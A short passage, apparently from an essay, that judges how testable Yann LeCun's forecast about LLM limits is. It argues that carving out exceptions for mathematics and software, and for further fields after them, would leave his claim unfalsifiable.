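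LeCun's forecast is the hardest to test. He has said when researchers might become convinced that they are on a good path, but has not named a particular result to expect by then. When LLMs began to produce new mathematics, he made an exception for mathematics and software but still held that LLMs can't reach human-level intelligence. That may be the right response, since he had always thought symbols were the easiest case. But if he made a similar exception for each new field, his claim would survive but become less and less useful for predicting what LLMs will be unable to do.
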